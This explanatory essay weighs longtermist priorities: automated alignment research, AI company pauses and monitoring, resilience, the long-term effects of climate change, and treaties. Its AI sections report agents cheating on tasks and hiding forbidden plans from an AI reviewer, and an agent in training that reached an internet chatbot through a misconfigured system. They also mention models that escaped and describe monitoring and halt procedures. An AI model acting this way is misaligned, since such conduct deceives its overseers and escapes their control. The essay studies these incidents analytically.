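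In another trial, a weaker model helped to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If this keeps working with each new generation of models, safety research might speed up along with AI development.

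The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheaters resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating partly because the agents weren't trying hard to hide it, and a more determined model might be harder to catch. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

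This approach works only on faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Where no measure exists, someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which proposal experienced researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

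The human results are not very encouraging either. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by letting the researchers talk, then keeping only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about and the pairs with clearly different scores. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might well have helped both, but people who fund safety research also have to choose between proposals without knowing which will work.

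*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why poor judgement could be worse than having no solution. AI and human researchers who know they have failed to make the next model safe can stop, but if their work contains an error that none of them notices, they will go ahead with false confidence. That would make the third factor negative.

Nobody can yet estimate that factor from data. Greaves and MacAskill simply judged that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least one in a hundred AI catastrophes. Such a figure depends partly on how much sooner a solution arrives because of present work. Suppose a technique removes 10% of the risk while it is in use, someone else would have found it two years later, and the danger is spread evenly over twenty years. Finding it now removes 10% × 2/20, or 1%, of the total risk. If someone else would have found it a month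 later, the reduction is only about 0.04%.

Automation may therefore make some of today's work less valuable. If agents will soon find most measurable fixes within two days, finding one now saves little time. Better measures of faults that nobody can yet detect would stay valuable for longer, because agents need them to find fixes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

Companies can affect the risk more directly by deciding what to train and release. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

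A second pause came in September, when an agent in training exploited a badly configured address system to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added two independent barriers.

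On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current rules. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before public release. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

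The pauses themselves changed little, because they lasted less than a month in total and nobody expects a delay that short in the arrival of transformative AI to matter. They were useful because of what OpenAI repaired while the work was stopped. Cutting the time needed to halt a job from two and a half hours to 35 seconds could prevent a great deal of damage, but only if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

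Whether these changes last depends on OpenAI, since a company can drop its own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some work or releases, but neither is stopping.

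Some of their employees think they should. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be made safe enough for the public. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and too few to show how common each view is among thousands of staff.

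Another proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that escaped in July and September, both internal, support this. Not releasing a model would prevent customers from misusing it but would not remove the danger from the company's own research.

### The case for strengthening institutions first

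In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and say the most neglected defence against AI risks is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

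The first part has good historical support. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. A hospital or a court that adopts AI will also have to change its procedures, retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Each step gives people time to notice problems.

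The evidence on safety research also supports their case. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and the results on research judgement fit that description. If neither people nor models can reliably tell which alignment ideas are good, it makes sense to spend more on measures that work whichever ideas turn out to be right. Secure software, rapid disease detection and backup power would limit the damage from a misaligned model, a criminal using an obedient one, or an accident with no AI involved. Their benefits would also appear within a few years, so people could learn what works, which they can't do with a project that aims only at the distant future.

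If this view is right, the four-factor calculation should use a lower chance of sudden catastrophe, and much of the useful work shifts from AI companies to the rest of society. Present decisions still matter. A government that accepted this view might spend as much on AI risk as one that feared an imminent takeover, but on different things.

Those who expect faster change have a weak reply and a stronger one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the weak one when it suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

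The stronger reply is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals and courts to adopt it. OpenAI's staff give models access to the company's source code and internal messages before any public release, and the company has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If AI does most AI research, several generations of models could appear while other organisations are still adapting to the first. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

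Resilience helps people recover from disasters, but not from extinction or from an AI system that permanently takes control. It can still make those outcomes less likely, for example by closing the security holes that an escaped model would use.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They could add that people did slow AI development in 2026, when OpenAI stopped training twice and held back a model, though no law required it to. But this was one company's choice, and several of Mills's sources fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. When reporters asked President Trump about AI risks in September, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

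### What the next few years could reveal

The clearest evidence about the speed of AI progress would come from inside AI companies. If AI systems do most of the research for two or three years and models still improve at the old rate, that would strongly support Kapoor and colleagues' view, because it would mean that something other than the supply of researchers determines the rate of progress. If the time needed for a given improvement falls from a year to a few weeks, that would count against their view, even if AI had hardly changed offices and hospitals.

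Tests of research judgement could also help to decide between them, but they need to include more than 92 pairs and use the results of the research instead of people's opinions about proposals. Models that reliably picked the projects that later succeeded would remove one of the main obstacles to automating research. If models kept proving famous theorems for several years but still chose projects badly, open-ended work would look like a lasting limit on automation.

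On tractability, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's new faults using only what is known about earlier generations. Researchers could write down the predictions before each training run and count how many come true. A good record would justify a much higher estimate of the share of risk that safety work can remove. Repeated surprises would suggest that developers are mostly fixing faults in models they are about to replace.

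Incidents will be harder to interpret, because better monitoring finds more of them. Their number matters less than how far each one goes before someone stops it, and whether the company's own monitors or an outside victim noticed it first. OpenAI's response would also be informative if a competitor that trains its models with internet access took a clear lead. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to keep its own models offline at a much greater competitive disadvantage than in 2026.

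## Climate decisions: effects that last for millennia

Burning fossil fuels is the clearest case of a present choice with predictable effects on the long-term future. If someone burns a tonne of coal today, some of the carbon dioxide will still be warming the planet in 10,000 years. People who work on AI safety, by contrast, have little idea how much they are changing the odds of a catastrophe. But it is harder to say how much the long-term effects of warming matter compared with the risk of extinction than to predict that they will occur.

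### Where the carbon goes

After a moderate release of carbon dioxide, the amount left in the air falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

| Time after release | Share still in the air | Main process removing it up to then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 40% | uptake by plants, soils and the upper ocean |
| 1,000 years | about 25% | mixing into the deep ocean |
| 10,000 years | roughly 10% | reaction with calcium carbonate, mostly on the sea floor |
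| Hundreds of thousands of years | close to zero | weathering of silicate rocks |

Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009), in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*, explain these stages and compare nine models of them. In seawater, carbon dioxide reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate, which stays dissolved. This uses up carbonate, so each tonne the ocean absorbs leaves it less able to absorb the next. Surface water also takes centuries to mix into the deep ocean. In the models, a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) takes about 250 years to get most of the way to a balance between air and sea, and about 20% then remains in the air. Burning nearly all the world's fossil fuel would release about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which would take about 450 years and leave 35%.

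Over the next 3,000 to 7,000 years, the acidified seawater dissolves old shells and other calcium carbonate on the sea floor, which lets the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. The rest leaves the air only as carbon dioxide and rain break down silicate rocks on land and the products form new limestone in the sea. After a natural release of carbon 55 million years ago, the climate took perhaps 150,000 years to recover.

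Official reports used to give carbon dioxide a lifetime of 50 to 200 years, which covers only the first stage of its removal from the air. If 10% of the carbon stays in the air until silicate weathering removes it, over about 100,000 years, that 10% adds 10,000 years to the average lifetime of all the carbon released. Archer and colleagues estimate the average at 12,000 to 14,000 years, or about 45,000 if weathering takes four times as long.

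Warming fades even more slowly than carbon dioxide, because each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds about the same amount of warming. If the concentration rises from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million to 1,120 (two doublings) and then falls to 560, two-thirds of the extra carbon dioxide has gone, but half the eventual warming remains. Clark, Shakun and colleagues (2016) report in *Consequences of twenty-first-century policy for multi-millennial climate and sea-level change* that 60–70% of the peak warming would remain after 10,000 years.

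All this assumes that nobody takes the carbon back out of the air. Removal methods other than tree planting now offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil fuel emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). At $100 a tonne, less than most of these methods cost today, removing this year's emissions would cost $4.3 trillion, or nearly 4% of world output. A civilisation ten times richer might think that worth paying. In Tarsney's model, such a clean-up would count as a cancelling event. But it would not bring back an extinct species or quickly rebuild a melted ice sheet.

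### Rising seas

Sea level lags far behind temperature because ice sheets take thousands of years to melt. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, estimated how far the sea would eventually rise:

| Peak warming | Rise after 2,000 years | Rise after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2–3 metres | 6–7 metres |
| 2°C | 2–6 metres | 8–13 metres |
| 3°C | 4–10 metres | 10–24 metres |
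| 4°C | 12–16 metres | 19–33 metres |
| 5°C | 19–22 metres | 28–37 metres |

Forecasts for 2100, which get most of the public attention, are mostly below one metre.

Clark and colleagues project that sea level will rise 25 to 52 metres within 10,000 years. Their lowest scenario, which they describe as about 2°C of warming, gives 25 metres, more than twice the middle of the IPCC's range for 2°C. Much of the gap may come from the amount of carbon. The scenario adds 1,280 billion tonnes of carbon to the 470 billion that people had released by 2000. The total, equivalent to about 6,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would warm the world by about 2.9°C under the IPCC's rule of thumb of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's range for 3°C reaches 24 metres. Antarctica is the largest uncertainty, since it contributes up to 24 metres of the rise in this scenario.

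An ice sheet can also pass a threshold beyond which it keeps shrinking even without further warming. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland, so as the ice edge retreats it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated both thresholds at about 1.5°C of warming, with wide ranges of 0.8 to 3°C for Greenland and 1 to 3°C for West Antarctica.

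Nils Bochow and colleagues found in 2023 that Greenland's ice could survive temporarily crossing a temperature threshold if temperatures came back down within a few centuries. If temperatures stay high, Greenland could lose all of its ice. In Clark's three higher scenarios, this happens within 2,500 to 6,000 years and adds enough water to raise the sea by 7 metres.

About 1.3 billion people, 19% of the world's population in 2010, lived on land that the sea would eventually cover in Clark's lowest scenario. In 25 coastal megacities, at least half the populated area would be flooded. But the flooding would take far longer than most buildings last. Even at the fastest projected rates, 2 to 4 metres per century, people would have time to move, though they would lose the land and everything they couldn't take with them.

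### What another year of emissions adds

The Global Carbon Project expects people to emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil fuel emissions fell by 0.4%, partly because the conflict in Iran reduced oil use, but emissions from peat fires and forest damage rose by more.

Clark and colleagues estimate that the first 470 billion tonnes of carbon committed the world to a sea-level rise of about 1.7 metres, and that the next 470 billion will add about 9 metres. This year's emissions contain 11.8 billion tonnes of carbon, so by a rough calculation they add about 23 centimetres to the eventual rise. Using the midpoints of the IPCC's ranges for 1.5°C and 2°C instead gives about 16 centimetres. People have already released more than half of the second 470 billion tonnes, and at the present rate will release the rest by the mid-2040s.

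Governments have not promised cuts that would prevent this. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest emissions report, says the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Even in the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century. That scenario would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

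The Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, and current policies for up to 2.8°C. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave 2.3–2.5°C for pledges and the same 2.8°C for policies, so the outlook under the pledges has worsened. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Using the middle of the IPCC's ranges, sea level after 10,000 years would be six or seven metres higher with 3°C of warming than with 2°C.

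### Lost species and a delayed ice age

The effects of extinctions last longer than raised sea levels. Mark Urban estimated in 2024 that warming of 2.7°C would threaten about 5% of species with extinction, and the highest emissions scenario nearly a third. In 2018 Matt Davis and colleagues calculated that mammals would need three to five million years to replace the evolutionary diversity they are likely to lose in the next 50 years, mostly for reasons other than climate. That recovery would take hundreds of times longer than the 10,000 years in the sea-level projections, and it would produce different species from the ones lost.

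One very long-term effect of carbon emissions might be good. Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues found in 2016 that releasing 1,000 to 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon would postpone the next ice age by at least 100,000 years. At the height of the last ice age, ice covered most of Canada and Scandinavia. The possible benefit complicates the claim that climate change has predictably bad effects, but it is a weak reason to burn coal now. Even without those emissions, the next ice age would probably be about 50,000 years away, and people who wanted to prevent it could release greenhouse gases then.

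A lasting physical change also doesn't necessarily do lasting harm. Once people have rebuilt their cities inland, a higher sea may do them little harm beyond the loss of the land it covers. If climate change makes life 10% worse this century and adaptation halves the damage every century after that, the total loss is only 20 years' worth of value, even if the sea stays high for 10,000 years. Heat in the tropics and the loss of wild species would be harder to adapt to.

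Discounting would make even large harms a thousand years away count for almost nothing. Clark and colleagues object that discounting can't determine what people owe to hundreds of later generations, who have no part in the decision. Longtermists agree, but they make the same objection to discounting the harms of extinction, so rejecting discounting doesn't by itself make climate the top priority.

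### Could climate change cause an existential catastrophe?

In 2020 Ord put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. He thought it very unlikely that human emissions could cause a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans would boil away. He also argued that even with 20°C of warming, people could survive the heat on many coasts and highlands. His estimate therefore largely reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something.

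John Halstead gave lower estimates in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length review from 2022. He built several models of the direct risk of human extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. For indirect routes such as war, he struggled to get the risk above 1 in 1,000. He argues partly that expected emissions have fallen, which makes extreme warming less likely, and that mammals did well in past climates far hotter than today's. Those climates are good evidence that a hot planet can support life, but the mammals didn't depend on harvests, and the climate usually changed much more slowly then.

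In the same year, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers know too little about the worst outcomes because they have rarely studied them. The paper gives no probability for these outcomes but proposes research on famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and especially on how each could worsen the others. In one scenario, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. Those places include parts of two nuclear powers, and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs.

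Halstead could be right about every mechanism he examined and still be too confident in his estimate of the total risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning misses something important, and that the true risk would then be 1%. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times his ceiling for direct extinction. But the same reasoning would raise a small estimate for almost any danger, so it supports the research Kemp wants more than it supports any particular figure.

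Matthew Burgess, Justin Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr. replied that extreme scenarios are already overstudied, because so many papers assume a level of emissions that is no longer plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that moderate emissions could also cause extreme warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected. For example, if warming were 50% higher than the 2.8°C expected under current policies, it would reach 4.2°C. Both sides have a point, because researchers have often modelled how very high emissions would affect crops and floods, but have rarely studied whether a nuclear-armed state with failing harvests would be more likely to go to war.

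Most of the evidence on climate and war is about fighting within countries. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts how climate affects the risk of such conflict. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk over the previous century, and they thought poverty and weak government mattered more. They gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk, and a 26% chance that 4°C would.

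A small indirect effect could still outweigh the direct one. If hostility over water, food and migration raised Ord's one-in-six estimate for all existential risks by a hundredth of its value, it would add 1 in 600, which is more than his whole estimate for climate change. The hundredth is a guess, and nobody has good data to replace it. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that burning easily mined coal now could also make it harder for survivors to industrialise again if civilisation collapsed for some other reason.

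### Climate harm and extinction risk compared

Suppose climate change makes every year 10% less valuable for 10,000 years and has no effect after that. The loss is 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000 years of value. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million gains an expected 10<sup>-6</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> years, which is also 1,000. Preventing all of the climate damage would then be worth as much as this reduction in extinction risk, which is too small for anyone to detect.

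Suppose instead that humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every century, as in a version of Thorstad's Simple Model. Humanity then has a 37% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, when the climate loss occurs, so much of that loss still counts, and its expected size is 6.3 centuries. But surviving this century is now worth only 100 centuries, so the one-in-a-million cut is worth 0.0001 of a century, or about four days. The expected climate loss is about 60,000 times as large.

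The table shows both amounts, in centuries of value, for different levels of risk in later centuries. In every row except the first, the risk this century is the same as in later ones.

| Extinction risk in later centuries | Climate loss | One-in-a-million cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.0001 |
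| 20% | 0.4 | 0.000005 |

If the risk stays at 1% per century, even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century, less than the climate loss. The ranking depends much less on the risk this century than on the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and then zero for a billion years, the tiny cut is again worth about 10 centuries, against a climate loss of about 8. Two people could therefore agree about the harm from warming and the risk this century, yet rank the two problems in opposite orders because they disagree about how long the future will last.

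The sums compare the sizes of two effects but leave out how much a given amount of money can change each one. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the risk stays constant at 1% per century, that cut is worth 0.001 centuries. For the climate, suppose that the whole 10% loss comes from a further 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that preventing a tonne costs $50. Then $1 billion prevents one part in 100,000 of the loss, which is worth about 0.00006 centuries. AI spending therefore does about 16 times as much good, even though the future is short. If a donor could instead prevent a tonne for $1, perhaps by helping to make clean technology cheaper, climate spending would do three times as much good as AI spending.

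In a billion-year future without later risk, AI spending is worth a million times as much as climate spending if cutting emissions costs $50 a tonne, and 20,000 times as much if it costs $1. Even a 1% chance of that future makes the AI spending worth about one century in expectation, roughly 300 times as much as the climate spending at $1 a tonne. To put climate first on long-term grounds, one would therefore have to be nearly certain that lasting safety won't come, find much cheaper ways to cut emissions, or refuse to let a small chance of an enormous future decide the matter.

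## What international agreements can and cannot fix for the long term

A country that pays to cut its emissions shares the benefit with every other country. The same goes for most work that makes extinction less likely. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. The United States, with about 4% of that population, would gain $2 billion. India and China, with a little over 17% each, would gain nearly $9 billion each. No government acting only for its own citizens would pay for the programme alone, even though its benefit to the world would be five times its cost.

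Economists call safety of this kind a global public good. As Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward*, economic theory predicts that the world will have far too little of it, because each country would prefer others to pay. An agreement can solve this. If countries split the $10 billion by population, the United States would pay $400 million for its $2 billion benefit.

### A race that both countries lose

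Cooperation is harder when a country also gains an advantage by being careless. Suppose two countries are developing a new generation of AI that will be worth 100 in total, unless it causes a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If they go at the same pace, each gets 50. If only one of them cuts its safety work, it finishes first and gets 60, which leaves 40 for the other. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, and each country that cuts safety adds ten percentage points. The expected results are:

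| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 49, B 49 | A 35.2, B 52.8 |
| A cuts safety | A 52.8, B 35.2 | A 39, B 39 |

A gains 3.8 by cutting safety whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both cut safety, each ends up with 39 instead of 49, and the risk of catastrophe is 22% instead of 2%.

Better information might be enough to prevent this. If each cut added more than about 16 points of risk, neither country would gain by making it, even without a treaty.

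The countries could also agree to share the gains equally, whoever finishes first. Cutting safety would then give a country 44 instead of 49. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests a deal of this kind, in which the United States might promise to share power and benefits with China if China let it develop superintelligence alone. The essay concedes that this is a lot to ask. China would have to trust a promise that the United States might not need to keep once it had superintelligence.

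Without such a deal, an agreement needs penalties. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be above 7.6 to deter cheating. If they catch one in ten, it has to be above 38, over three-quarters of what a careful country can expect to get. Verification matters so much because catching more cheats lowers the penalty needed. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in September that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were voluntary, and no rival had promised to match them.

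Countries that race repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because a country that cheats gains 3.8 once and then loses 10 in every later round if the other country cheats in return. Forethought thinks the United States and China are in this position, since spies would soon discover a broken promise. But if AI progress became fast enough for a single burst to decide who dominates the world, there would be no later round in which to punish cheating.

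### What treaties have achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that agreements can work. Its members have phased out about 99% of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to a 2022 UN assessment, the layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which people kept using more of these chemicals every year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone.

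Some of the cuts would have happened without the treaty. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and chemical companies were looking for substitutes. The US government estimated at the time that acting alone would bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost $21 billion, so the United States had no dilemma like the one in the race. The treaty probably made more difference in poorer countries. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid developing countries to switch.

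The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, but a secret AI training run can't be detected that way.

The effect of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to judge. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But countries that didn't want a bomb were the most likely to join, and American promises to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea gave them less need for one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for such differences in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North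 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The treaty has done little about the largest arsenals. The United States and Russia own nearly 90% of the world's warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Forecasts of warming this century have fallen from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement to about 2.8°C under current policies. Much of this improvement came from cheaper solar and wind power, which governments had been subsidising since long before 2015. But even if the agreement itself prevented only 0.1°C of warming, the IPCC's figures imply that the sea would be about 60 or 70 centimetres lower in 10,000 years than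 it would have been otherwise.

The ozone treaty has been far more successful, but its effects may not last as long. The most common CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years, so whenever people stopped making them, the ozone layer would have recovered within a few centuries.

Most treaties have a poorer record than the Montreal Protocol. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help.

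None of these treaties is 60 years old. A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. Such a treaty can still change the distant future if it gets people through a danger that ends before the treaty does. Treaties therefore have a large role if humanity is in a short time of perils, and a much smaller one if the danger never ends.

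### Would a united world be much safer?

Thorstad thinks political unity would make countries care at most twenty times as much about existential risk, which is too little to restore astronomical stakes. He writes that many countries have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each government cares about by no more than twenty.

The figure of twenty is too low for most countries, since only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The factor is about 24 for the United States and about 120 for Britain. But it is less than six for India and China, so the correction does little to help Thorstad's opponents on China's AI.

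A larger problem is that risk need not fall in proportion to how much governments care about it, because a small change in incentives can have a large effect when it ends a race. If a single government ran both countries in the race, its expected value would be 98 from being careful and 78 from cutting safety, so it would be careful. It would have only twice as much at stake as either country had alone, but the risk would fall from 22% to 2%, a factor of 11.

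Even so, Thorstad's conclusion mostly holds. The remaining 2% risk comes from the technology, not the rivalry, so unity can't remove it. If the same risk returned every century, the future would be worth 49 centuries on his Simple Model, compared with about 3.5 at a risk of 22%. That would be an excellent result for any treaty, but it is far short of a billion years. A world government elected by everyone alive would also have no voters from later centuries, when nearly all the people longtermists count would live.

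### Dividing the stars

An agreement about space could matter long after it expires, because the first division of the stars might be permanent. Forethought's essay on path dependence argues that this could happen if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to bring weapons across light years, while the defender could use the energy of a whole star. If attackers need three times the defender's resources to win, a group with more than a quarter of the stars is safe even from all the others combined. If they need a thousand times as much, 0.1% of the stars is enough.

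Each group's share would then depend on how the stars were divided. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, most stars would go to whoever led in space technology at the time. In an auction, they would go to whoever was richest. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but what they had to trade would still depend on the original division.

Space settlement could also start sooner than most governments expect. Forethought estimates that the Sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Nobody could do this today, but machines that build more machines might make it possible soon after superintelligence.

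History gives reason for doubt, because castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way to beat them. The first owners can keep their stars forever only if no such discovery is left to make and they never lose control to rebels or to successors with other aims.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. But it doesn't clearly settle whether a company may own what it extracts, so a company might be able to mine away an entire asteroid that no state could claim.

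The United States agrees with mining companies that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets them keep what they extract. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own the space resources they extract, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that many other countries have signed, treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put mining under international rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The Outer Space Treaty has no court to settle disputes, and any member can leave a year after giving notice.

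The most urgent gap in international agreements may concern activity within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting anyone. Forethought therefore suggests delaying large-scale space mining and settlement, and adding a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. On Ord's figures, a twenty-year delay would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only about 60 out of 20 billion.

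### Rules that expire

Nobody knows yet how to divide a galaxy fairly or what rights AI systems should have. Since AGI might one day enforce a treaty forever, Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. They could lapse after 20 years, or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, in case AI speeds up events so much that 20 years is too long. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, because he thought no generation had the right to bind the next.

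A short term can also make an agreement easier to reach. Governments created Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements that permanent ones replaced nine years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But a temporary rule can easily become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

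Other rules could take effect only when some event triggered them. For example, countries might agree now to limit space mining if the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. They might find this easier to accept while nobody knows which country will be ahead by then. The agreement would be harder to keep later, when the leading country had the most to gain by withdrawing.

Expiry dates work best for institutions whose successors can reverse their decisions. If a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone needs renewal every 20 years, and has a 90% chance of being renewed each time, it has a 66% chance of lasting a century and a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. A 20-year permission to settle other stars would have the opposite problem. Its effects would continue after it expired, because nobody could call back the settlers who had already left.

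### When a treaty would not be enough

Controlling some dangers might require far more power than any treaty has created. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys its inventors' civilisation unless people take extraordinary precautions. He imagines that physicists had found an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Almost anyone could then have blown up a city. If one person in a million wanted to do so today, there would be about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss about 80.

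Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction remained unlikely. He doesn't claim that it is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

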